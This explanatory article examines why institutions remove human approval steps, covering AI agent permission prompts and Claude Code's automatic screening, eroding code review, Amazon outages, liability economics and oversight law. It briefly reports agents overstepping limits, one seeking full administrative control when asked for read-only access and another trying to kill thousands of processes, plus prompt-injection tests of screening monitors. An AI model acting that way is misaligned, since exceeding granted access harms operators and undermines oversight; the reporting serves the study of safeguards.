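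When there really is no time to approve each shot, people can still decide in advance where a weapon may operate, for how long, what it may fire at and what should make it stop. A navy could let a ship's gun fire automatically at fast objects heading straight for it, but require approval for anything slower. These rules only work for situations that someone foresaw, so people must still monitor the system and revise the rules if the situation changes, as it did for the Patriot crews.

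That work can also come under pressure. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the 10 officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, so this may change. But the office that helps teach staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 positions by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

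The Pentagon is also speeding up the approvals needed before a weapon is used. Under a memorandum on drone defences, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and finish most legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. An official who refuses a request must send written reasons to a task force, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Some of this is sensible, because slow paperwork harms soldiers under drone attack and repeating a safety review of an unchanged weapon for the same use wastes time. But an extra week of review before deployment can be worth far more than an extra second on each shot, because one review may cover thousands of shots that no one has time to examine, and a flaw it misses can recur in all of them.

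## Why are companies removing approval steps for AI agents?

AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by editing files, running commands or making payments. Companies are removing approval steps for them mainly because of the number of requests. An agent may need permission for hundreds of small actions in a day, and it stops work each time until somebody answers. Unlike an air-defence crew, which may have only seconds to decide because a missile is on its way, a programmer can usually take as long as she likes to decide whether to let software delete a file.

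Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every command and file change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users therefore couldn't give it a large task and walk away. Suppose an agent needs an hour to repair a program and asks permission 40 times. If the programmer is busy with something else and takes three minutes to notice each request, the job takes three hours, including two of waiting. She could watch the screen instead, but then the agent saves her little time.

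A company can replace these prompts with limits set in advance, much like the pre-trade limits at a broker. An agent might be free to edit files in one folder or spend up to $50, but have to ask before going further. The company can also have a second AI model screen each action and block those that look dangerous. Or a person can review the finished work, as programmers already do with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before merging. Reviewing one pull request takes far less time than approving the hundred commands that produced it, but the review comes too late if one of those commands wiped a customer database or paid a fraudster.

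### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They may read the prompts and still approve nearly all of them, because most of the commands are probably harmless. But they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. People seem to engage more with a plan than with a prompt about a single command, although they may also reject a plan because it made them realise they wanted something else.

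Many users have stopped answering approval prompts. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands through without asking. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A rule that permits all Python programs, for example, also permits one that deletes files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. These users would otherwise have no check, so automatic screening can make them safer even if it is worse than a careful person. The software company Gusto adopted automatic screening because tired engineers were starting to bypass the prompts.

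### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic tested how well people check commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers to do programming tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. 143 of the testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command, while Anthropic's screening software blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

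People caught only six dangerous commands that the software missed. If they had also checked everything the software let through, and behaved the same way, the total caught would have risen from 937 to 943, and 110 would still have got past both.

Asking a programmer to approve a command is worthwhile only if the expected loss she prevents exceeds the value of her time. Suppose each prompt takes ten seconds of her time, worth 25 cents, and one command in 10,000 would do $5,000 of damage. If she caught every dangerous command, she would prevent an average loss of 50 cents per prompt, twice the value of her time. At a catch rate of 13.6 percent, she would prevent less than 7 cents, so the review would lose money.

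But the testers weren't protecting their own work, and a developer whose own database is at risk may check commands more carefully. The comparison also used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the software blocks safe ones. Anthropic says that an agent usually finds another route after a block, which reduces the disruption from a false alarm but does not remove it. Anthropic sells the agent and gains when customers let it run for longer.

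Its data from real use also support automatic screening, but more weakly. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic screening. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

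Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, and the share that the screening missed fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read while working. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models with screening on. Even without screening, only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models, so the models themselves provided most of the protection in that test.

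On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making automatic screening the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. On October 22, it announced that most of its other apps would follow the next week. Claude Code still goes back to asking the user for approval if the screening software blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The software should never approve certain actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants them must leave automatic mode or run the command herself. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems its customers' businesses run on.

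The company says the screening has stopped agents in its own offices from exceeding their instructions. One agent was asked to arrange read-only access to billing records and tried to obtain full administrative control. Another tried to shut down about two thousand running processes and delete work in progress on hundreds of chips. These examples show that some agents still try to do much more than anyone asked and that the screening can stop them, but not how many such actions went through.

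### Watching instead of approving

Developers who switch off approval prompts may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped. These experienced users had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. Some of the difference may arise because people who dislike supervising every step are probably more likely to still be using an agent after 750 sessions.

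People mostly interrupt agents to steer them. The most common reason, in 32 percent of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Frequent interruptions are good evidence that people are paying attention to the direction of the work, but poor evidence that they would stop a destructive command, which may take less than a second to run.

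The same study covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. If complex tasks are riskier, a policy based on risk would produce the opposite pattern, but a person can't easily approve each step of a task that has thousands.

Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible. An agent that asked permission only for those would interrupt its user about eight times in 1,000 actions, few enough for the user to read each request. This method depends on recognising irreversible actions in advance. Claude estimated the 0.8 percent figure, and it couldn't always see what happened after an action left the company's systems.

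### Twice as many pull requests

Companies are also removing approval steps at the next stage, where people review finished code. AI now produces much of that code. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Companies' own figures are hard to compare because they can include both a line that a programmer accepted from an autocomplete tool and a program that an agent wrote alone. Counts based on public traces are lower. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found signs of AI in 17 percent of pull requests by the end of its study, but it could not detect AI use that left no trace.

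The most detailed account of what happens to review comes from a study of one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

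AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. He et al. compared developers with coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI use had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, these figures imply roughly the following:

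| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody read grew ninefold. Reviewers still scrutinized AI's work. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments than the same author's other work of similar size, and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging. The company kept up by letting work bypass its reviewers, and late in the study it began letting AI approve some pull requests automatically.

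In the 224 organisations, pull requests with signs of AI were less likely than others to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. The review rate for other pull requests stayed at about 80 percent throughout.

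*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Developers who didn't own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. For code written without AI, the pattern was reversed. Projects would use reviewers' time better by giving the most scrutiny to changes from developers who know the code least.

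### What can a flat revert rate show?

At the company in He and colleagues' study, reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in code quality, because engineers should have had to undo more work if the company had begun merging a lot of obviously broken code. The share of pull requests that the company accepted also fell, from 91 to 85 percent, but this merge rate is a weak measure of quality once software approves some of the work.

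The evidence that quality stayed the same is weaker. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. If a team goes from 10 reverts in 1,000 pull requests to 14 in 1,800, its revert rate drops from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, but its customers have encountered four more faults serious enough to require a revert.

Engineers can also patch a fault instead of reverting the change that caused it. In the study by He and colleagues, pull requests that fixed bugs grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired new AI-written code or old faults that AI had made easier to fix. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to add a feature there. This is mildly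 reassuring, although someone else may have fixed any faults.

Some faults take much longer than two weeks to appear. A security hole does no damage until somebody finds it, and badly organised code may cause trouble only when the next team tries to change it. AI-written pull requests increased fastest after November 2025, so much of this code was less than six months old when the study ended. Reviewers also learn how a program works by reading changes to it, and the revert rate doesn't measure the knowledge they miss when they stop reviewing.

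The results fit two explanations. Human review may have been catching few serious faults, in which case the company was right to cut it. Or the faults may be accumulating undetected by either measure. He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can go through without human review, set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and keep track of the code that nobody has read.

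### The argument for taking people out

In his book *No One Works Here*, Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT Sloan, makes the business case for removing approval steps. In an excerpt that MIT Sloan published in August as *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, he predicts that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that insist on a human in the loop for decisions "a machine could have made yesterday". This applies the argument of the two navies to business. The argument is strongest where customers will leave a company that takes an extra day, and weaker where the delay only affects an internal deadline.

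Cheek adds that he means only decisions that might not need a person. Much therefore depends on how a company identifies them. Anthropic's experiment supports removing people from the approval of individual commands, at least when they see dozens in a row, but it isn't evidence for letting an agent decide whether a product is ready to launch.

Meta has automated decisions of that second kind. NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk reviews for new features, including privacy reviews. Previously, staff had to approve such changes. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues.

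Both accounts could be accurate, since nine in ten changes to an app may well be minor. But the team that wants to launch a feature also answers the questionnaire about it, so the team has a reason to describe the feature as harmless. According to NPR's documents, Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as risks to young people, where a small change can do a lot of damage.

Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, argues from human limits rather than competition. He told *The Register*, a technology news site, that a person who repeatedly approves agents' actions starts out doing a good job, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares this to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones, a process called the normalisation of deviance. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*,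 quotes the interview and points out that Amazon earns money when its customers run many agents without waiting for people. Amazon's financial interest is a reason to look for independent evidence. The drop from 17 to 5 percent among Anthropic's testers matches what Brandwine describes, and a large body of older research on automation also supports him.

Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, narrow permissions and a complete log, and the employee who started it remains responsible for what it does. Hembree reports that Brandwine also found that agents choose safer routes when their instructions explain why an action would cause an outage, rather than only forbidding it. This responsibility gives the employee a reason to choose an agent's permissions carefully before it starts, when she has time to think. Her being responsible can't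 stop an action she didn't foresee, so the narrow permissions have to do that.

### Amazon adds checks of its own

While Brandwine was arguing against repeated approvals, other parts of Amazon were adding reviews. In December 2025, an incident involving an AI coding tool disrupted a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could cause the same problem with any developer tool. It also said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to the live systems that customers use.

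In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes reports by the *Financial Times* and CNBC based on internal documents. An early version of one document named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

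The best-known measure, according to a *Financial Times* account carried by The Straits Times, would require a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Roytburg that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. In a statement on March 11, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that the cause was a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. An engineer had followed wrong advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal guide.

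If Amazon's account is right, the outage happened even though an engineer was in the loop, because the engineer trusted the agent. A second reviewer would have helped only if they knew the guide was out of date, as a senior engineer might well have. Amazon's statement also suggests limiting how much of the site one mistake can affect, which would work equally well against errors by people and by agents.

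The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports, also from internal documents, that the extra friction was temporary and applied to about 335 systems that customers depend on directly, such as ordering and payments. This is compatible with Brandwine's objection to repeated approvals, because he was describing a person who answers prompt after prompt while an agent works. Someone reviewing a finished change to the payment system makes a single decision, and that change could stop millions of orders.

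Companies have to keep the number of senior reviews small. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI had written about 90 percent of pull requests by April 2026, so a rule requiring senior approval for all AI-assisted work by junior staff would have sent most of that work to a small group of senior staff. They would soon have faced the same choice between delaying the work and approving it unread. A rule based on how important the system is, rather than on whether AI helped write the code, gives them fewer changes to read.

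## Who pays when the human check is removed, and what does the law require?

Amazon lost sales when its shopping site stopped taking orders for six hours, so it had its own reason to add human review. A claims office that wrongly refuses a claim may lose very little, because the claimant bears most of the cost.

In the hypothetical claims office, reviewing the riskiest 10,000 claims prevents 840 errors a month and leaves the office and its claimants together $276,000 better off. An office that considers just its own budget will pay for the review only if it bears enough of the $400 loss from each error.

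### How much of the loss must the office bear?

The flagged claims have an error rate of 14 percent and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, so each $6 review prevents 0.084 errors on average, which works out to $71 per error prevented. The office saves money by dropping the review if an error costs it less than $71, which is about 18 percent of the $400.

| Office's share of each $400 loss | Office's monthly gain from the review | Everyone's monthly gain |
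|---|---|---|
| 100% | $276,000 | $276,000 |
| 50% | $108,000 | $276,000 |
| 18% | about $0 | $276,000 |
| 10% | −$26,400 | $276,000 |

An office that bears a tenth of the loss saves $26,400 a month by dropping the review, while its claimants lose $302,400. This can happen even if everyone in the office understands the figures.

As its share of the loss falls, the office will also cut back on review before ending it entirely. The second-riskiest tenth of claims had an error rate of 3 percent, and reviewing them gained the office $12,000 a month when it bore the whole loss. It will stop reviewing those claims once it bears less than $333, or 83 percent, of the loss from each error.

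Some mistakes make the office money. Suppose it wrongly refuses a $300 claim, and the claimant has to borrow to pay the bill and ends up $700 worse off. The office has gained $300, but the two together have lost $400. If a reviewer catches the error, the office has to pay the $300 as well as her wages. Reviewing the flagged claims would therefore save the office money only if a court charged it more than $371 per error.

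### Sending the bill back

Lawsuits, appeals, reputation and insurance can all make an institution pay for mistakes that it would otherwise leave to others.

American judges have a well-known rule for deciding whether leaving out a precaution was negligent. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour in 1944 and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if they leave out a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. He held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

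The same rule would give the right answer in the claims office. Reviewing a flagged claim costs $6 and prevents an expected loss of $33.60, so skipping the review would be negligent. Reviewing one of the other 90,000 claims prevents an average loss of only $1.60, so skipping that review would not be negligent. But to apply the rule, a court would need the office's error rate and the share of errors its reviewers catch, and the office holds those records.

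Few people will sue over $400. If one wrongly refused claimant in ten sues and recovers the full loss, each error costs the office an average of $40, too little to justify keeping the review. Damages of $714 per successful claimant would be just enough to justify it. For the office to bear the full $400 per error on average, a court would have to award each successful claimant $4,000. Penalties can also be too high. If each error cost the office $1,200, it would spend $6 per claim on review even at a 1 percent error rate, where review prevents an average loss of only $2.40 per claim.

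Claimants can share the cost of a lawsuit by suing together, but any compensation may come years later. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed people whom the state's software had falsely accused of fraud to seek damages, almost nine years after the system started. New European product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, cover software but compensate for injuries, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses such as those caused by a bank refusing someone a loan.

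Appeals are cheaper than lawsuits. If 18 percent of wrongly refused claimants appeal and nine in ten of them win $400, each error costs the office about $65 on average. If each appeal also costs $100 to handle, the average rises to $83 and reviewing saves the office money again. At an appeal rate of 12 percent, the average is only $55. An office could therefore make it profitable to stop reviewing by writing less helpful refusal letters, so that fewer people appeal, and it would then make more errors.

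Reputation gives an institution a reason to prevent mistakes when its customers notice them and can leave. A shopper knows when a checkout page fails, but a refused borrower rarely learns that she would have repaid, and someone claiming unemployment benefits can't go to a rival agency. Sometimes the person harmed isn't the customer. SCHUFA's customers are lenders, who will complain about borrowers who default but may never learn that some of the people they turned away would have repaid.

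Liability insurance can weaken or restore an office's incentive to keep human review. If the premium doesn't depend on the office's error rate, the insurer pays for mistakes and the office saves money by dropping the review. An insurer that can see the error rate could charge less if the office keeps reviewing. But it would need records of past errors and their costs, which may be scarce for new software.

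### When work becomes cheaper to produce than to check

Economists Catalini, Hui and Wu extend the problem from one institution to a whole economy in their working paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). They argue that with the spread of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of work by itself, the scarce resource will be people's capacity to check the results.

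The core model numbers all tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. Automating task *i* costs *i*/*K*, where *K* stands for computing power and accumulated knowledge. A firm automates the task if that cost is less than *w*, the wage of a person who could do it. As *K* grows, firms automate more tasks, until they automate all of them.

The cost of checking task *i* is

*w* × (feedback time of task *i*) / (experience of the people checking).

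Feedback time is how long it takes to discover a mistake. A coding error may appear in milliseconds, while a bad investment can take years to become apparent. The model treats that wait as a cost, even if the expert spends only an hour reading, because she stays responsible for the outcome. This assumption suits investments better than insurance claims. A reviewer can compare a claim with the policy in ten minutes, even if the claimant would need a year to prove a mistake.

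A firm can afford to check a task only if checking it costs less than the firm's verification budget. Catalini and colleagues sort tasks into four groups by the cost of automating them and the cost of checking them. Tasks in the "safe industrial zone" are cheap to automate and affordable to check. Those in the "runaway risk zone" are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. People still do the tasks in the other two groups, whether or not anyone can afford to check them.

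Suppose that software can do 40 percent of tasks more cheaply than people, and people can afford to check half of all tasks. Suppose also that easily automated tasks are no easier to check than others. The table shows what happens when computing power and knowledge double, and then when checkers lose experience.

| Share of all tasks | At first | *K* doubles | Checkers also lose experience |
|---|---|---|---|
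| Cheaper to automate | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Affordable to check | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Automated and affordable to check | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| Automated but too expensive to check | 20% | 40% | 48% |
| Measurability gap (first row minus second) | −10 points | 30 points | 40 points |

Catalini and colleagues use the measurability gap as their main measure of danger, and in their model AI systems drift away from what people want whenever the gap is positive. The first column shows a weakness of this measure. The gap in that column is negative, so the model predicts no drift, even though a fifth of all tasks are already automated without affordable checking. The paper acknowledges that the gap can be negative and that what matters is the share of tasks in the risk zone.

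### Why firms would deploy it unchecked

In the model, firms use the unchecked software anyway, because they gain from the cheap work and bear only part of the harm. Like the claims office, but on a larger scale, a firm sets its verification budget to minimise the cost of checking plus its share of the expected harm. The budget therefore rises with the firm's liability and with the number of AI agents it runs, and falls as the agents become better at doing what people want. If the firm pays for none of the harm, the budget falls to the minimum.

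Checking also benefits other firms, which can use the tools and knowledge it produces. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the checking to others.

The paper calls the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality. To calculate it, the paper multiplies the number of agents by the share of their work that nobody checks and by how far they depart from what people intended. With 1,000 agents, half of their work unchecked and a departure of 20 percent, the economy loses the equivalent of 100 agents' work. The formula counts all checked work as sound. If checkers caught only 60 percent of the bad work in the half they checked, as in the claims office, the loss would be 140 agents' work.

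According to Catalini and colleagues, human review erodes in two ways. Junior staff lose the routine work that would have taught them to check others' work, which they call the Missing Junior Loop. Experts also produce data that helps replace them, which they call the Codifier's Curse. When a senior claims handler corrects the software, her correction can train the next version. She might prefer to keep her knowledge scarce, but if she refuses to share it, another expert can take the same pay for doing so.

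If these forces prevail, the paper predicts a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply but much of it is of little use to anyone. It recommends making firms liable for harm, requiring insurance, building better monitoring tools and paying for simulated practice to train people to check AI's work. It also says insurers can't price the risk until regulators require standard incident reports and auditable records, and that the largest failures may be uninsurable.

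In Murray's MIT Sloan article *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini predicts that the firms that profit will be those that understand the risks well enough to underwrite them. The paper also promotes blockchains for keeping records and paying agents. Catalini co-founded a payments company and helped create Facebook's planned digital currency, so that advice needs independent support.

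### Which parts are proved?

Farsight, a Danish magazine about the future, describes the paper as an economic model, a scenario, a warning and a set of recommendations. These parts deserve different degrees of confidence.

The core model includes a proof that automation will outrun checking if computing power keeps growing and human experience doesn't. This result follows almost directly from the two cost formulas. A second proof shows that experience declines if routine work disappears and practice doesn't replace it. The Codifier's Curse is outside the core model, and the sections on liability, wages and AI that checks other AI are sketches, with the full mathematics left for a later version.

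The core model holds the wage fixed, so more experienced checkers make checking cheaper. One of the sketches conflicts with this because it allows wages to rise faster than speed. An expert who works twice as fast but charges three times as much per hour makes each check 50 percent more expensive. Taken literally, the sketch would mean that losing experienced checkers makes checking cheaper, the opposite of the main result.

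The paper also assumes that using AI to check AI greatly worsens the drift, because the two systems share blind spots. They may, but in Anthropic's test, screening software caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Those commands were obviously dangerous, so the test is weak evidence about subtle mistakes that two similar systems might both accept. Researchers can measure how often AI checkers share the errors of the systems they check, and the rate probably differs between tasks.

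The core model also treats each task as either affordable to check or not. It leaves out sampling, though the paper discusses it. The claims office removes 42 percent of all its errors by reading a tenth of its files, and companies could sample agents' work the same way.

Catalini and colleagues don't test their predictions against data. They cite other people's research on individual parts of their argument, such as falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. They also give the Flash Crash and the 2021 Texas power grid failure as early examples of hidden risk. Both involved badly designed systems, but neither shows that firms deployed AI because checking had become too expensive. A direct test would be to follow firms over time and see whether those with less liability check less of their AI's work and cause more harm.

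### The hearing George Eldridge didn't get

Long before AI, courts had to decide how much human attention a case deserves. In 1972 the US government stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after officials read a questionnaire he had completed and reports from his doctor and a psychiatrist. He could have a hearing later and receive the missed payments if he won, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped.

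In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge and set out three factors for such cases. The first is how much the person stands to lose. The second is how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake and how much another safeguard would help. The third is what that safeguard would cost the government. This test closely resembles the rule for reviewing a single case. Unlike an office that looks only at its own budget, the court counts the loss to the person affected.

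The Court thought that doctors' reports were fairly reliable, and that someone who lost disability benefits could turn to welfare. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because people on welfare might have nothing else to live on. Justice Brennan noted in his dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture after the benefits stopped, and the whole family had to sleep in one bed.

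The Court also considered reversals on appeal as a measure of error, but the reversal rate ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 percent, depending on which decisions one counted. It declined to rely on these figures alone and said that procedures should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Having an unusual case therefore does not by itself give a person the right to a hearing, even if the standard procedure is especially likely to produce the wrong decision.

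The *Mathews* test doesn't require a human to make the decision. An agency could argue that accurate software and a prompt hearing afterwards satisfy it. The agency would need good evidence of its error rate, and notices that people can understand and answer in time. The test applies only to the government, so a private insurer owes its customers only what their contracts and other laws require.

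### European and British rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on their explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, they can still ask for a person to intervene, give their side and contest the result. This safeguard works much like an appeal, so it helps only those who use it.

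An institution may try to avoid these duties by having someone click "approve". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) includes this kind of regulatory arbitrage among the ways law encourages institutions to add a person. European regulators say in their guidance that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Since the SCHUFA judgment of the EU's highest court, a lender's formal sign-off is not enough on its own to avoid the duties either.

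In 2025 the same court ruled on how automated decisions must be explained. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used the data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

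Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The main data protection changes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect in February 2026, and institutions may now generally let software make significant decisions alone. They must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, contest the result and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as medical records. The Act counts a decision as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. A British claims office could therefore issue many refusals without human review if it kept enough staff to answer people who object.

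The EU's AI Act regulates the design of systems as well as individual decisions. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, override their output and stop them. In most cases it doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

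Article 14 also requires overseers to be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since telling students to verify a computer's instructions did not reduce their errors in Skitka's flight experiment.

High-risk systems include those that score people's credit, price life and health insurance, or decide who gets public benefits. Systems that handle ordinary insurance claims are not on the list. Software that only applies rules written by people, as Robodebt's averaging did, would probably not count as AI under the Act.

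The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Article 22 applies in the meantime.

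### Can a required reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made only by software, some stressed that officials could depart from the software's advice, and others required meaningful human input. Green argued that all three rely on people to oversee algorithms, which research shows they do badly. An agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the official who reviews it. The requirement makes the algorithm look safer without making it safer, and it protects the agency and the software's supplier from blame.

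Sterz and colleagues find it ironic that institutions often buy software because they think people make too many mistakes, then rely on the same people to catch the software's mistakes.

Before agencies use an algorithm, Green wants them to show that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then to give the public a chance to examine and approve the plan. The Swedish breast-screening trial shows that such evidence can be gathered, though few agencies could randomly assign 106,000 people to two procedures. Green's argument is weaker as a case against all human checks, because some reviewers catch errors, as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did.

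A reviewer who can't prevent a mistake may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

A 2018 crash partly fits the description. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.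 She deserved some blame because she could have watched the road, but people are bad at monitoring automated systems, which is the job Uber had given her.

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. Three of them, all except the intention to do the job, also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. So an institution that gives a reviewer too little time or information to be effective also removes the grounds for blaming her.

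### Nine jobs for one reviewer

Lawmakers often require a human without saying what for. Crootof and colleagues call one version of this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that software lacks judgment, so they add a person who has it and wrongly assume the combination will have the strengths of both. People and software working together create new problems, as happened with the radiologists who double counted evidence.

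*Humans in the Loop* distinguishes nine roles. The examples in the table apply them to the claims office.

| Role | What the person is there to do | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and bad fits | Spots a misread medical code |
| Resilience | Act when the system fails | Pays urgent claims during an outage |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explains why the policy doesn't cover a loss |
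| Dignitary | Treat the affected person with respect | Listens to the claimant |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Faces questions about a wrong refusal |
| Stand-in | Represent other people or human values | Speaks up for policyholders |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Holds a large payment overnight |
| "Warm body" | Keep a person in work | Keeps her job |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Guides a claimant through the form |

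A reviewer's role affects which cases they should see. Someone who corrects errors should read the riskiest claims, while someone who is there to slow decisions down should delay payments that the office couldn't recover. Someone who listens to claimants should see those who want to be heard, whatever their risk score. One reviewer with a quota of sixty files an hour can't do all of this, because she has little time for anything beyond meeting the quota to keep her job.

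Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers specify the human reviewer's role and then regulate the whole system, including its design, the reviewer's workload and the organisation she works in. They draw on rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, fields where safety engineers have long studied how people and machines fail together.

### Reasons besides accuracy

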